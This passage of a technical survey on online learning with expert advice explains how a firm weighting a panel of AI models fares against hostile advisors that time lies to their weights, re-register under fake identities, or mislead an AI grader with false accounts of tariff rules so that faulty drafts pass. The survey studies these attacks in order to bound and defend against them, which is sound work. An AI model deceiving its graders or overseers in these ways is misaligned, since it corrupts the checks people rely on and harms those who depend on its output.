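The first term accounts for finding the first good advisor, and each switch adds ln(N/α), or 6.9 in this example. The last term accounts for giving some weight to bad advisors every day. Over 1,000 days with five switches, the total is about 47. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) describes the rule as sharing information across advisors, which makes it better at keeping up when the best advisor changes.

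The floor helps hostile advisors too. The rule treats a model caught lying the same as an honest model that went through a bad period, so both regain weight. The liar can recover without outperforming any other model. If all ten models agree from now on, the ordinary update changes nothing, but the sharing step keeps pulling every weight towards 10%. Under a plain Bayesian mixture, the liar's weight would stay where it was for as long as the models agreed.

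A lying advisor can regain weight faster by giving the true outcome twice the probability that everyone else gives it. It can do this whenever it knows the answer and the others are unsure. The table starts with a liar at the weight floor in a panel of ten.

| Fraction shared (α) | Floor | Days of mere agreement to regain 5% | Days of doing twice as well to hold a majority | Cost to the firm over 1,000 days without a switch |
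|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6 | 7 | 105 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 68 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 692 | 13 | 1 |

Lowering α from 10% to 0.1% makes passive recovery more than a hundred times slower but adds only six days to active recovery. The liar's relative weight roughly doubles on each good day, so it needs only a few more doublings to recover from a floor a hundred times lower. An operator worried about an informed liar therefore gains fairly little from a small α.

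Mourtada and Maillard use a fraction that shrinks over time, α = 1/t on day t, so the firm doesn't have to guess how many switches to expect. A model caught later therefore takes longer to regain its share. If the firm catches a model on day t and the model merely agrees afterwards, it needs another t days to get halfway back to an equal share. A model caught on day 1,000 has 5% again on day 2,000.

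### New arrivals

A lying model can skip the recovery if it can return under a new name. The firm cannot refuse all newcomers, because new models keep appearing and some are better than any on the panel. Mourtada and Maillard assign each newcomer the firm's own loss so far, as though the newcomer had been a silent specialist since the first day. It therefore starts with neither a clean record nor a loss too large to make up. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) uses the same method to add predictors one at a time from an infinite list.

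The remaining choice is the starting weight, and the simplest option is to give every model the same one. If an eleventh model joins a panel of ten, it then gets 1/11 of the weight (9.1%) under logarithmic loss. An adversarial model whose weight has dropped to 0.001% can therefore multiply its influence by about 9,000 by re-registering as a new model.

Another of their choices is much less generous to newcomers. Everyone who arrives on day t shares a starting weight of 1/t, on a scale where the original panel has a total of 1. A lone newcomer on day 1,000 therefore gets 0.1% of the weight. If that newcomer is honest, the firm's regret from that day on could reach 6.9 instead of 2.4. The benefit is that a thousand fake newcomers who all arrive on day 1,000 share the same 0.1%. But fake newcomers can get around the rule by arriving one at a time. If one arrives every day from day 1,001 to day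 2,000, and they all agree with the panel, together they end up with 41% of the weight.

### Fake identities

Fake identities can sharply raise the limit on a mixture's extra loss, even though the regret bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of advisors. Suppose a firm gives equal prior weights to ten honest models that always assign the true outcome 90% and one liar that assigns it 0.1%. The liar can add at most about 0.1 units to the firm's total loss. If the liar's owner registers it 999,990 times, the panel has a million equally weighted members and the limit rises to ln 100,000, or about 11.5.

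The logarithm hides who is in control at the start. The fakes hold 99.999% of the initial weight, and the first two days go as follows:

1. On day one, the firm gives the true outcome a probability of 0.1%, the same as the fakes do. Its loss is 6.9.
2. On day two, the fakes still have 99% of the weight. The firm gives the truth 0.9% and loses 4.7.

By day three the honest models hold 89% of the weight, and the firm assigns the truth a probability of 80%. In the first two days, the fakes caused nearly all the harm the bound allows. If the firm had a critical shipment on one of those days, a good prediction on day three would do little to make up for getting it wrong.

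The fakes' weight falls this quickly only because they were so confident. Under Hedge, a wrong answer cuts an advisor's weight by at most a fixed factor, however bad the consequences. If weights halve after each mistake, a million identities that lie every day keep their majority of the weight for 17 days. At a learning rate of 0.06, which suits 100 advisors over 10,000 days, they keep it for 192 days.

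One possible defence is to detect copies by their similarity and count them as one. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested such a defence in a system where hospitals jointly train a model and fake hospitals submit harmful updates. Without a defence, the model's AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell to 0.57 when a third of the participants were fake. The similarity rule gave identical fakes a weight of zero and kept the AUC at 0.89 even when 60% were fake.

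The rule had worked perfectly against careless copies, but it failed when each fake added its own random noise. The honest hospitals were all learning from the same clinical patterns, so they now resembled one another more than the fakes did, and the rule started to penalise them instead. Five fakes went from about a third of the weight in round 10 to all of it by round 26.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. Two identical reports may come from independent observations, while two very different reports may be based on the same observation. No rule based only on the reports can always distinguish these cases. In a panel of AI models, ten matching answers might be ten separate judgements, or they might all come from one model under ten names. The firm has to get this information elsewhere, for instance by verifying who runs each model. It can then give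 each operator one share of prior weight to divide among its models.

### Capping the harm each identity can do

A firm that cannot verify identities can still limit what each identity can do. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami summarise the *influence limiter*, an algorithm they introduced in 2007. They intended it for websites that recommend films or articles based on other people's ratings, where a seller may create accounts to promote a product.

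Raters give their opinions of an item one after another, and each opinion may shift the site's prediction of whether a particular user will like the item. Once the user rates it, the site calculates how much each shift increased or reduced the prediction's error. Raters build up credit by reducing errors. Before the next item, the limiter scales down each rater's influence so that the rater can do no more harm than its credit plus a small starting allowance of c/n. No rater can therefore cause net harm of more than c/n, and n fake identities cannot cause more than c in total.

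This limits the harm a silent specialist can do. Under the specialist rule, an identity that had never spoken would have determined the outcome on the critical day if nobody else spoke. Now it has only its starting allowance, so with c = 1 and n = 1,000 it can do at most 0.001 units of harm that day, even if nobody else speaks.

An advisor also earns credit only by improving the prediction. Kutty and Sami, whose budget-based scheme builds on the limiter, point out that an advisor gains nothing by repeating earlier advisors, because its report doesn't change the forecast. A hostile model can maintain or regain weight under Hedge or fixed share by agreeing with the honest models, but under the limiter it has to contribute something useful before they do.

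The drawback of this protection is that the limiter ignores most of what honest newcomers say until they have a record. Resnick and Sami prove that the information discarded from each honest rater, over all the items that person ever rates, is at most proportional to log(n/c). The bound is logarithmic because a rater's allowance can grow exponentially. If the allowance doubles with every accurate rating, it takes ten ratings to grow from 0.001 to 1, and 20 to grow from a millionth to 1.

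They also prove that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better. An informed rater and one that guesses at random look alike until both have rated many items, so any system that limits the harm from guessers also has to ignore informed raters for a while. If the number of fake identities has no limit, the system has to ignore everyone forever, so no useful recommender can fully protect against them.

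The proven cap covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so a hostile rater may be able to submit a rating that does no harm at the time but causes the algorithm to misinterpret later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious threat for recommenders than for financial markets, because the attacker can often predict exactly how a well-known algorithm will respond. Kutty and Sami later allowed for such attacks in their model and still obtained a regret bound, assuming that honest data follow a known family of probability distributions.

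*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, copes better with large numbers of fakes by assuming that, as on real sites, a few very active honest users vote on a large share of the good items. If D such users cover most of the good items, and at most M fakes vote on any one item, the number of bad recommendations a user receives grows only in proportion to D × log M. When a recommended item turns out to be good, the system raises its trust in those who voted for it, but only if the voters it already trusted had not given it enough help, so fakes gain nothing by voting for obviously good items.

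Using a year of data from the news site Digg, Yu and colleagues estimated that 12% of recommendations would be bad under the worst attack, with up to ten billion fake votes per item and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure was 4% for a user who had joined a month before the attack. This result is consistent with the impossibility proof because the proof makes no assumption about how many raters are honest or how they behave, while the protection here depends on a few prolific honest voters. A panel of AI models could use the same idea only if some honest models had answered most of the questions that matter.

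### Sharing experience with users who may lie

The limiter and DSybil protect one user from other people's opinions. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) considers many users who choose among the same advisors and want to learn from one another. For example, 1,000 firms might consult the same AI models. After each shipment, a firm sees how well every model would have done and may post the scores on a public board. Honest firms post accurate scores, but hostile firms can post anything.

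The aim is low regret for the honest firms, compared with the single model that would have served them best as a group, without knowing which firms are honest. One could create a specialist for every possible set of firms, which gives advice only when a member of that set has a decision to make. The specialist for the true honest set would do well, but 1,000 firms form 2^1000 sets, far too many to keep weights for.

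Christiano gives each model its own small learning algorithm, which decides which firms the model should advise. It learns to advise a firm when doing so has raised the model's weight in the past, and to stay silent otherwise. If a hostile firm keeps reporting terrible scores for a good model, the model's algorithm learns to stop advising that firm, and the false scores stop lowering the model's weight.

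A cleverer liar could post scores that alternate between slightly good and slightly bad. These multiply the model's weight by 1 + ε one day and 1 − ε the next, leaving 1 − ε² of it, even though the scores average to zero. At ε = 0.1, the model loses 1% of its weight with every pair of reports. The full algorithm adds a penalty for this volatility, so models learn to avoid such firms as well.

If a fraction α of N firms is honest and each firm makes k decisions with M models to choose from, the regret of a typical honest firm is roughly

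√( k × (ln M/(αN) + H(α)/α) )

where H(α) = α ln(1/α) + (1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)) measures how hard it is to work out who is honest. A firm that learns alone has regret of about √(k ln M). The next table compares the two for 1,000 firms with 100 decisions each. It leaves out constant factors and a smaller term, so the figures are meaningful only relative to one another.

| | A million models to choose from | Ten models |
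|---|---|---|
| Each firm learns alone | 37 | 15 |
| Firms share, 90% honest | 6 | 6 |
| Firms share, 50% honest | 12 | 12 |
| Firms share, 10% honest | 18 | 18 |

When nine out of ten firms are lying, an honest firm still gains from sharing if there are a million models to choose from, but it does about as well or slightly better on its own if there are only ten. This is because working out whom to believe takes the same effort however many models there are, while a firm can easily find the best of ten by itself.

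## How much a hostile advisor can extract from a known rule

The guarantees so far are upper limits on harm. Etesami et al. and Bayraktar et al. work out how much harm a hostile model can actually do in the setting described earlier, where one model is honest and the other is hostile and knows both the firm's rule and the right answer.

Write q for the honest model's chance of being right on any day. The hostile model knows q, but not what the honest model will say today. The firm averages the two answers, so its loss is the share of weight behind the wrong one. If the hostile model holds a share p of the weight, a day can go in four ways:

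| Hostile model | Honest model | Firm's loss | Hostile model's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Right | p | Falls |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | Same |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | 1 − p | Rises |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | Same |

The benchmark is a firm that follows only the honest model and loses 1 − q per day on average. Our firm loses p more than the benchmark on days when only the hostile model is wrong, p less on days when only the honest model is wrong, and the same amount on all other days. The examples below use q = 0.8, which makes the benchmark's average daily loss 0.2, and halve a model's weight after each mistake it makes.

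### Plans fixed in advance

Suppose the hostile model gives the wrong answer every day. Its share falls each time the honest model is right, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. Those shares are also the firm's expected extra mistakes, and they add up to about 1.3 no matter how long the firm uses both models. Over 1,000 days, the firm expects about 201 mistakes instead of 200.

Etesami and colleagues prove that the hostile model can't do much better with any plan it fixes before the first day. The extra loss over N days is at most of order √(N log N), so the extra loss per day becomes negligible as N grows. A lie does the most damage when the liar's share is high, and a truthful answer helps the firm least when that share is low. But the share changes only on days when the two models disagree, and a model following a preset plan can't choose those days. Its share moves towards 0 or 1, where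 successive shares are so close together that the damage from a lie and the benefit from a truthful answer nearly cancel.

The best preset plan for a short period is still more complicated than constant lying. In simulations, the advisor closely matched it by repeating one lie and four truthful answers (the ratio for q = 0.8) for the first half of the period, then lying until the end.

The weighting rule seems more robust than Etesami and colleagues conclude. They judge it not very robust because a naive liar does almost as much damage as a sophisticated one, but both do little more damage than the honest model's own mistakes would have done.

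### A plan that watches the weights

Bayraktar and colleagues analyse a simple plan that lets an adaptive attacker do better. The hostile model gives a false answer when its share is 1/2 and a true one when its share is 1/3.

1. At 1/2, it lies. If the honest model is right, which happens 80% of the time, the share falls to 1/3. Otherwise it stays at 1/2. The firm's expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6.
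2. At 1/3, it tells the truth. If the honest model is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, the share returns to 1/2. Otherwise it stays at 1/3. The firm's expected loss is 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.133.

Whichever share it has today, it has a 20% chance of being at 1/2 tomorrow. In the long run the firm therefore loses 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.133 = 0.227 per day. If p is the share at which the model lies and p′ the next one down, the general formula is

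long-run loss = 1 − q + q(1 − q)(p − p′)

The excess is about 27 mistakes per 1,000 days and continues indefinitely. The hostile model can't be identified by its error rate, because it deliberately answers wrongly on only 20% of days, which matches the honest model's error rate.

Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no adaptive plan can achieve more than 1 − q², which is 0.36 here. The fixed-rate bound for Hedge gives a tighter limit of 0.277. The accounting of extra losses shows that the most any plan can achieve in the long run is 0.227.

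Each time the hostile model lies alone, its share drops a step, from p to p′, and it must be right alone to regain that step. Each such pair of days adds p − p′ to the firm's loss. With halving from an equal start, the widest step is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If the model lies on a fraction x of days, it lies alone on 0.8x of all days and is right alone on 0.2(1 − x). The number of pairs can't exceed the smaller of these, which is largest at x = 0.2, where both are 16% of days. The extra loss per day is therefore at most 0.16 × 1/6 ≈ 0.027. Lies that the model never makes up for add only the 1.3 mistakes calculated earlier.

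The ceiling of 0.36 is loose because its derivation treats the heavier model as if it had all the weight. That assumption is accurate for a majority vote, where each pair can add a whole mistake to the firm's total. A hostile model with slightly less starting weight can cause a loss of 0.36 per day against the deterministic vote described earlier. Averaging the answers instead of following the heavier side removes more than four-fifths of the excess.

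The size of the cut matters too:

| Weight removed per mistake | Most long-run loss per day | Limit from the fixed-rate bound | Total extra loss if the hostile model always lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.204 | 0.211 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 0.227 | 0.277 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.265 | 0.512 | 0.6 |

Sharply cutting an advisor's influence quickly stops a crude liar, but it gives a patient liar more to exploit because each well-timed truthful answer restores a lot of influence.

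With halving, the excess is never more than a sixth of the honest model's error rate, so it is small when the honest model is good. A firm whose honest model errs 1% of the time would lose at most about 1.17% per day in the long run.

### The best plan for a limited period

If the attacker knows how many days remain, Etesami and colleagues show how to compute its best plan by working backwards. On the last day it should always lie, because its future influence is worthless. On earlier days it compares two totals. Write V(p) for the most loss it can cause from tomorrow onwards with share p, and p↓ and p↑ for the shares one step down and up:

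- lying gives 1 − q + qp + qV(p↓) + (1 − q)V(p)
- telling the truth gives (1 − q)(1 − p) + (1 − q)V(p↑) + qV(p)

The number of possible histories at least doubles each day, but the number of possible shares grows by only two, because a step down and a step up cancel. Computing the plan for N days therefore takes at most about N³ operations, which is feasible for an attacker on an ordinary computer.

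The same paper simulates a hostile model with a fifth of the starting weight against four honest ones. When all four had the same accuracy, the firm's loss was close to its loss in the two-model case, where a single honest model holds their combined weight. The match was worse when their accuracies ranged from 30% to 70%. In both cases the honest models averaged 50%, which is no better than guessing, so the simulations provide little evidence about a panel of good models.

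These attacks require the hostile model to know the answer in advance. If the outcomes can follow any sequence and the hostile model has no information about them, its best strategy is to guess at random each day. An honest model that is right 80% of the time soon outperforms it and receives nearly all the weight.

### Why a falling learning rate removes the excess

A permanent excess of 27 mistakes per 1,000 days is consistent with the theorem that regret grows only with √T, because that theorem assumes a learning rate tuned to the number of days. With permanent halving, the term rT/8 in the bound allows about 87 extra mistakes per 1,000 days, well above 27. If the firm instead tunes the rate for 1,000 days and two models, the rate is 0.074 and the firm's regret is at most 19.

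Bayraktar and colleagues let the rate fall over time, to √(8 ln 2 / t) on day t. By the standard theorem for falling rates, regret is then at most about 38 over 1,000 days and 118 over 10,000. The extra loss per day tends to zero, so the firm's long-run daily loss returns to 1 − q. No averaging rule can do better against a model that is always wrong, because both models are wrong whenever the honest one errs, and the firm then takes a full loss.

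The falling rate's advantage over plain halving takes time to appear. At 1,000 days, its guarantee of at most 38 mistakes is weaker than the roughly 27 that the hostile model can extract from halving. At 10,000 days, halving allows 267 mistakes, and the falling rate is clearly better.

How the firm applies the falling rate also matters. The theorem covers a rule that recalculates each model's weight daily by applying that day's rate to the model's *total* past loss. The formula printed in the paper instead multiplies yesterday's weight by a factor that applies today's rate only to today's loss. The two rules give the same weights only when the rate is constant. Under the printed formula, a mistake on day 10 permanently lowers the logarithm of a model's weight by ten times as much as the same mistake on day 1,000.

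A hostile model can exploit this without watching the weights. Suppose it tells the truth for 640 days and then lies for 360. The honest model's early mistakes have cut its weight so much that the hostile model keeps control for most of the remaining time. The firm makes about 340 mistakes instead of 200, and over longer periods the loss approaches 0.36 per day, the same as under majority voting. If the firm recalculates weights from total losses, the same plan loses its advantage after about 160 days of lying. The published conclusion therefore holds for the rule in the theorem, but not for the formula as printed.

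### Advisors that want influence

Some advisors want influence and don't care how well the firm does. For instance, the firm might pay a vendor each time it follows the vendor's model. The vendor gains nothing from the firm's mistakes, but it may still misreport its model's predictions if that raises the model's weight.

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) is motivated by opinion polls. FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls into election forecasts, also published ratings of the pollsters, and a pollster with a low rating could lose business. In the paper's model, each advisor forms a private belief, reports any probability it likes, and tries to maximise its expected weight.

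Whether honesty pays depends on how the firm scores the reports. Say a model believes a shipment is 70% likely to clear:

| Report | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Absolute loss, the distance between the report and the outcome, rewards exaggeration. An advisor that assigns an outcome a probability even slightly above 50% minimises its expected loss by reporting 100%. If one model assigns yes a probability of 49% and another assigns it 100%, they report 0% and 100%. A firm that weights them equally then gets an average of 50%, although their actual estimates average 74.5%.

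Squared loss is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that an advisor's best report is always its true belief. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that if the firm multiplies each weight by a factor that depends only on that advisor's report and the outcome, truthful reporting is optimal exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule. The result also holds for advisors that collude to maximise their combined weight, because one advisor's report doesn't affect another's weight.

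A firm that counts mistakes has an absolute loss, but using absolute loss to set the weights would encourage exaggerated forecasts. Suppose the firm sets the weights by squared loss instead and consults three models. The first always says 50%, and the other two always give opposite, certain answers and take turns being right. All three have an average absolute loss of 0.5, so they are equally useful to the firm. But the first model has an average squared loss of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the others, so it gains weight. It can then start giving certain, wrong answers, and the firm will follow it for a long time.

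With this example, Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that a deterministic vote weighted by squared loss can incur at least 2.25 times the best advisor's loss, compared with 2 times when advisors are honest. For a randomised rule the factor is at least 1.125, whereas with honest advisors it can approach 1. The regret therefore grows in proportion to time. They also prove that some gap exists for every truthful rule of this type, and for untruthful ones under mild conditions.

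A deterministic truthful rule keeps the loss within about 3.41 times the best advisor's in the long run, and a randomised one keeps it within 2.62 times. The standard vote can reach 4 times the best advisor's loss when advisors exaggerate.

These are worst cases, and their simulation gave more encouraging results. Ten artificial advisors switched at random between well-informed and poorly informed states. After 200,000 rounds, truthful rules had lost about 0.3% more than the best advisor, while the standard rule, whose advisors rounded every belief to 0% or 100%, had lost 14% more. A firm can also avoid the worst case if it is willing to judge itself by squared loss, because it can then use the same measure for its weights and its own performance.

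### When only relative weight counts

In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) object that advisors care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. When advisors care about their share, standard multiplicative weights is no longer truthful, even with squared loss.

For example, nine models put a shipment's chance of clearing at zero, and a tenth model's true estimate is 50%. If the shipment clears, the nine lose weight, so any weight the tenth keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The tenth therefore gains by reporting a chance above 50%. If the firm halves a model's weight after a full loss, the tenth model's best report is about 62%. If the firm cuts the weight by 5% instead, the best report is about 51%.

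The paper's solution is a rule called Weighted-Score Update, which adjusts the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − r × (advisor's loss − weighted average loss))

The shares always add up to 1, so the firm never has to rescale them, and rescaling created the incentive to misreport. An advisor's next share now falls linearly with its own loss. If the loss is proper, the advisor does best by reporting its belief. By the same calculation, colluding advisors can't increase their joint share for the next day by lying.

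The rule's regret is at most 2√(T ln N). For 100 advisors over 10,000 days, this bound is 429, compared with 152 for Hedge, so truthfulness weakens the guarantee by a factor of nearly three.

Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts that members of the public had made for 267 American football games in a FiveThirtyEight contest. It did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights, though Hedge did better than both. The test shows that the rule loses little accuracy, but it can't show whether the rule makes people more honest, because the forecasters had made their predictions under the contest's own scoring.

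### Advisors that plan ahead

An advisor that cares about its influence next month may still gain by lying under Weighted-Score Update, although the gains in the paper's examples are tiny. The incentive is much stronger when only the top scorer gets a prize. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) imagine an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob scores better if the event happens and Charlie scores better if it doesn't. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site, admitted to skewing predictions.

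Frongillo and colleagues show that a low learning rate largely solves this problem. Under multiplicative weights with squared loss and a rate r below 1/4, reporting more than 4r away from its belief is a bad choice for an advisor, whatever the other advisors say. Lower rates bring reports closer to beliefs, and regret measured against those beliefs grows only with √T, even when advisors plan ahead.

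The guarantee is informative only over a long period. At the rate that suits 100 advisors over 1,000 days, reports could differ from advisors' beliefs by more than 75 percentage points. Over 10,000 days, the maximum difference is about 24 points. The real distortion may be far smaller than the bound, since the tenth model above would shift its report by only one point at a 5% cut.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule that makes exact honesty optimal for advisors that plan ahead while keeping regret low. For each past event, the rule picks one advisor at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It then follows the advisor with the fewest points, and makes all the draws again the next day. An advisor can reduce its expected penalties only by reducing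 its expected loss on each event, so with a proper loss it has no reason to lie.

The regret grows roughly with √(TN) instead of √(T ln N), which for 100 advisors makes it nearly five times as large before counting a further logarithmic factor. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that exact truthfulness makes the factor √N unavoidable, but they have not proved it. Their result also assumes that each advisor treats different days as independent, so it does not cover an advisor that expects today's lie to change what its rivals report tomorrow.

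All these rules require the firm to see every advisor's report. A firm that pays for only one model's answer each day learns much more slowly. For advisors that look one day ahead, Freeman and colleagues first achieved regret of order T^(2/3) × (N ln N)^(1/3), and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) improved this to √(NT). With ten models and 10,000 days, ignoring constants, regret falls from about 1,300 to 320. For advisors that plan further ahead, the rule of Komiyama and colleagues still has regret of order T^(2/3) × N^(1/3), times a logarithmic factor. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends truthful rules to firms that follow several models at once.

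Truthful rules remove the reward for lying, which is enough to deter a vendor that wants its model followed. But a hostile advisor is willing to lose influence in order to lie. The two-state attacker loses influence every time it lies at 1/2 and the honest model is right, then regains it by answering truthfully. Against such an advisor, the firm still relies for protection on the regret bound and a learning rate low enough to make each recovery worth little.

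## Corrupted scores and advice that changes events

Every guarantee so far relies on the evening score. That score is hard to fake for customs clearance, because a shipment either clears or doesn't. Many tasks have no such check. Suppose the firm asks its models to draft customs declarations. Errors in a declaration are discovered only in an audit years later, so the firm has another AI model grade every draft the same evening. A hostile model can write drafts that mislead the grader.

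*Online Learning with Nasty Experts* (Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, 2025) gives a worst-case model of this problem. Each advisor has a true loss every day, but the firm sees only an observed loss, which an adversary may raise or lower. For each advisor, the differences between true and observed losses add up to at most C over the whole period. One advisor's true loss is always zero. The firm can use only observed losses to set its weights, but it aims to keep its true loss low.

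### A model that persuades its grader

Suppose the firm uses two models, one hostile and one honest, and the honest one is never wrong. Each day the firm files one model's draft, chosen at random in proportion to weight, and it halves a model's weight whenever the grader faults its draft. The hostile model's drafts always contain an error. For the first ten days they also contain a plausible but false account of the tariff rules, which leads the grader to mark the hostile draft right and the honest one wrong, so C is 10.

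The hostile model's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and so on, and the firm expects to file 8.7 faulty declarations in those ten days. On day 11 the firm repairs the grader, and every later score is correct. But the hostile model now has 1,024 times the honest model's weight, and it takes ten more days for the two weights to become equal. The firm expects to file another 10.5 faulty declarations after the repair, for a total of about 19, compared with 1.3 if the grader had been accurate throughout. Resetting the weights on day 11 would have prevented most of the later harm, but a firm can do this only if it knows that the grader was at fault.

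### The unavoidable cost of false scores

More advisors make the problem worse, because the grader can misjudge each of them by up to C. Suppose there are 64 models and C is again 10. For the first ten days, half of the models make an error every day, but the grader passes every draft. If the adversary picked that half at random, the firm has at least a 50% chance each day of filing a faulty draft, whatever rule it uses. From day 11, the grader correctly faults those 32 models and passes the other 32, half of which now make errors. The same split repeats every ten days until one model is left. After six rounds, the firm will have filed at least 30 faulty declarations on average, though the grader misjudged each model on at most ten days.

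In general, this construction costs any rule about ½ × C × log₂ N. A firm that knows C can come within a constant factor of that with a more tolerant version of halving. It chooses at random among the models whose observed losses total C or less, and drops the rest. It never drops the perfect model, and any model that survives has at most 2C of true loss, half of it observed and half hidden. The firm's expected true loss is then at most

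(2C + 1) × ln N + 2C

or 107 in the example with 64 models.

### Why a fixed learning rate does worse

Hedge with a fixed learning rate doesn't need to know C, but Papagiannis and colleagues prove that its true loss can grow with C². Their construction can be adapted to a firm that halves weights. Suppose there are 50 hostile models and one perfect one, and C is 100:

1. For 100 days, the grader wrongly faults the perfect model, which cuts its weight to 2^−100. Meanwhile, the first hostile model makes no errors, the second makes two, the third makes four, and so on. The grader faults these correctly, so each hostile model ends up with a quarter of the weight of the one before it.
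2. For the next 100 days, the first hostile model makes an error every day and the grader passes it. This model holds three-quarters of the total weight, so the firm files about 75 faulty declarations.
3. The second hostile model then does the same. The first keeps making errors, but the grader now faults them, so its weight collapses. The wrong drafts still have at least three-quarters of the weight. The other 48 models follow in turn.

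After 5,100 days the firm has filed at least 3,750 faulty declarations, even though one model was perfect. With the tolerant version of halving, the expected number would have been fewer than 1,000.

*Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts* (Sima, Papagiannis et al., 2026) shows how the learning rate r controls this. The firm's true loss is the loss the grader reports on the drafts the firm filed, plus the loss the grader hides. The standard bound for Hedge covers the reported loss. Each model can have at most C of hidden loss, which hurts the firm only in proportion to the model's share of the weight, so it adds at most C times the largest share that model ever holds.

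The remaining step is to bound the sum of these peak shares. Weights never rise, so when one model's share peaks, each model that will peak later still has at least the weight it will have at its own peak. The peaks therefore use up successive parts of a total that starts at N or less. This total cannot fall below the weight of the model with the best observed record, which is e^(−rL) if that model's observed loss is L. The inequality x ≤ −ln(1 − x) turns the sum of the peaks into a difference of logarithms, which is at most about ln N + rL. Leaving out constant factors, this gives

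true loss ≤ (ln N)/r + rCL + C ln N

L is at most C because the perfect model's observed loss is at most C, so the middle term can reach rC², which is quadratic in C when r is fixed. Setting r = 1/C reduces the whole expression to order C ln N, the best any rule can do. At that rate, 100 false marks cut the perfect model's weight to 37% of its starting value, rather than to 2^−100 of it, so the hostile models can't take control one after another. With the constants included, the limit for the panel of 51 is about 1,090 faulty declarations.

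### Restarting when C is unknown

A firm rarely knows how often its grader will be wrong. It could start with a high learning rate and lower it as observed losses grow, but Sima and colleagues prove that this can fail however the firm adjusts the rate. For any exponent β between 1 and 1.5, the true loss can be at least of order C^β, provided the panel is large enough relative to C. If the early rates are low, the firm loses too much when C turns out to be small. If they are high, the first scores spread the weights far apart, as in the example with 50 hostile models, and lowering the rate later doesn't bring them back together.

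The proof assumes that the firm multiplies each advisor's weight from yesterday by a factor that depends only on today's loss. Recalculating each weight from the advisor's total loss gives a different rule, as with the falling rates discussed earlier, and the proof as printed doesn't cover it.

Restarting solves the problem. The firm first guesses that C is 1 and sets the rate to 1 divided by the guess. When even the best observed record reaches twice the guess, the firm raises the guess to that record, recalculates the rate and resets all weights to 1. If C is 100, the firm restarts at most six times. The true loss is of order C × log C × log N, and Sima and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove the factor log C. They simulated their own worst case with 16 to 4,096 advisors over 20,000 rounds. Doubling C roughly doubled the loss with restarts, but multiplied it by about 2.7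 under a well-known rule that lowers the rate smoothly.

These results assume a perfect advisor. If the best advisor has a true loss of L\* and the firm knows both L\* and C, a tuned Hedge has regret of order √(C(C + L\*) ln N) + C ln N. When L\* is much larger than C, the first term is about √C times the usual regret, or about ten times when C is 100.

### A milder kind of corruption

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) proves a much lower bound under stronger assumptions. It assumes that the true losses are drawn independently each day from one fixed distribution, and that the best advisor's average loss is lower than every other advisor's by at least Δ. It also measures corruption differently, by adding up the largest error in any advisor's score each day. For the panel of 51, that sum is 5,100, because the grader misjudges at least one model every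 day.

With this definition, the grader can hide at most each day's largest error, whatever weights the firm uses. The total hidden loss is therefore at most C, and regret is of order (ln N)/Δ + C. Hedge achieves this without knowing C or Δ if the firm lowers the learning rate over time and recalculates the weights from total losses. If the firm applies each day's rate only to that day's loss, early false scores keep the larger effect that the higher early rates gave them. Regret can then grow at least in proportion to C/Δ, which is ten times C when the margin Δ is 0.1.

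The choice between the two models depends on how the grader fails. If it makes errors only occasionally, the shared total stays small and the result of Amir and colleagues applies. If each vendor can learn to persuade the grader separately, the errors add up across vendors, and the firm should expect regret of order C log N. Purely random errors are a different problem. Bhatt and Kostina (2025), in *Prediction with expert advice under additive noise*, derive limits on regret when scores contain, for example, Gaussian noise. Sima and colleagues note that such work assumes the firm can estimate the true losses from the noisy ones.

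### Scoring only the advice that was followed

So far the firm has graded every model's draft every day. If grading is expensive, it may grade only the draft it files. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, because a gambler learns about a slot machine only by playing it.

The usual remedy is to divide each observed loss by the probability with which the firm chose that model. A model chosen 1% of the time then gets an estimated loss of 100 times the observed loss on days when the firm uses it and zero on other days, which is correct on average. But the estimates are noisy, and the firm has to keep trying models that look bad. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) summarises the effect on regret, which for N models grows with √N instead of √(ln N). For 100 models over 10,000 days, ignoring constants, regret is about 1,000 instead of 215.

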